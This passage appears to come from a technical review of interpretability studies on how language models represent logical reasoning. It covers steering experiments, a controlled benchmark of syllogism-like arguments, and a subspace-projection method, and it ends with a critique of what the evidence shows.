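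In a search that used no labelled steps, Zhang and colleagues also looked for features that make the model's predictions more certain. Changing the resulting "confidence" direction reduced reflection steps on the AIME problems from 90.5 to 33.8. The researchers still specified certainty as the property to search for.

Sahoo and colleagues compared steering along the direction between two kinds of reasoning with steering along 20 random directions of the same strength, a control that any such experiment needs. Their direction corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, and the random ones corrected 31.7% on average. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.286), but they tested at most 15 questions, so they could have missed a real effect.

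### Every form in every wording

The design that best separates logical form from format is the one in Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*. They combined eight forms of argument with 48 subjects, real or invented words, and 14 kinds of wording, which gave 10,720 arguments after a few exclusions. Four of the forms, for the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", are:

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid |
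|---|---|---|
| The desk is cool. | It is pink. | yes |
| The desk is not cool. | It is not pink. | no |
| The desk is pink. | It is cool. | no |
| The desk is not pink. | It is not cool. | yes |

The other four use a rule with a negated second half. Every form occurs in every wording, and "not" is equally common in valid and invalid arguments, so neither the wording nor "not" shows whether an argument is valid. Plausibility doesn't either, because the words are invented. This matters because *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that models' judgements of validity and plausibility influence each other, as people's do.

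Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the smallest set of directions that a model needs for this task. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 and μ is an average vector from unrelated text, they replaced each vector h at one layer by

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

which keeps only the variation along those directions. Training adjusted U until the altered model gave nearly the same answer probabilities as the original. It needed no gold labels, since the original model's output was the target, right or wrong.

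In Qwen3-8B, two directions out of 4,096 at layer 22 were enough to keep accuracy close to normal, and in Gemma-4-12B, one out of 3,840 at layer 21 was enough. The directions also worked for invented words and for three kinds of wording absent from training. Removing them reduced accuracy on the arguments to about chance but mostly preserved performance on factual questions, memory tasks and multiplication. Many of those tasks used the same answers, "1" and "2", so the directions do more than choose between two symbols.

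This experiment is much stronger evidence about reasoning than RISE because it changes a middle layer, tests new wordings and checks that other abilities survive. It still may not have found a representation of logical form. Training required only that the model keep its answer, and a single direction can easily encode the answer "valid" or "invalid" without distinguishing the two valid forms in the table. To show that a model represents the forms themselves, a probe would have to distinguish those two in wordings not used to train it.
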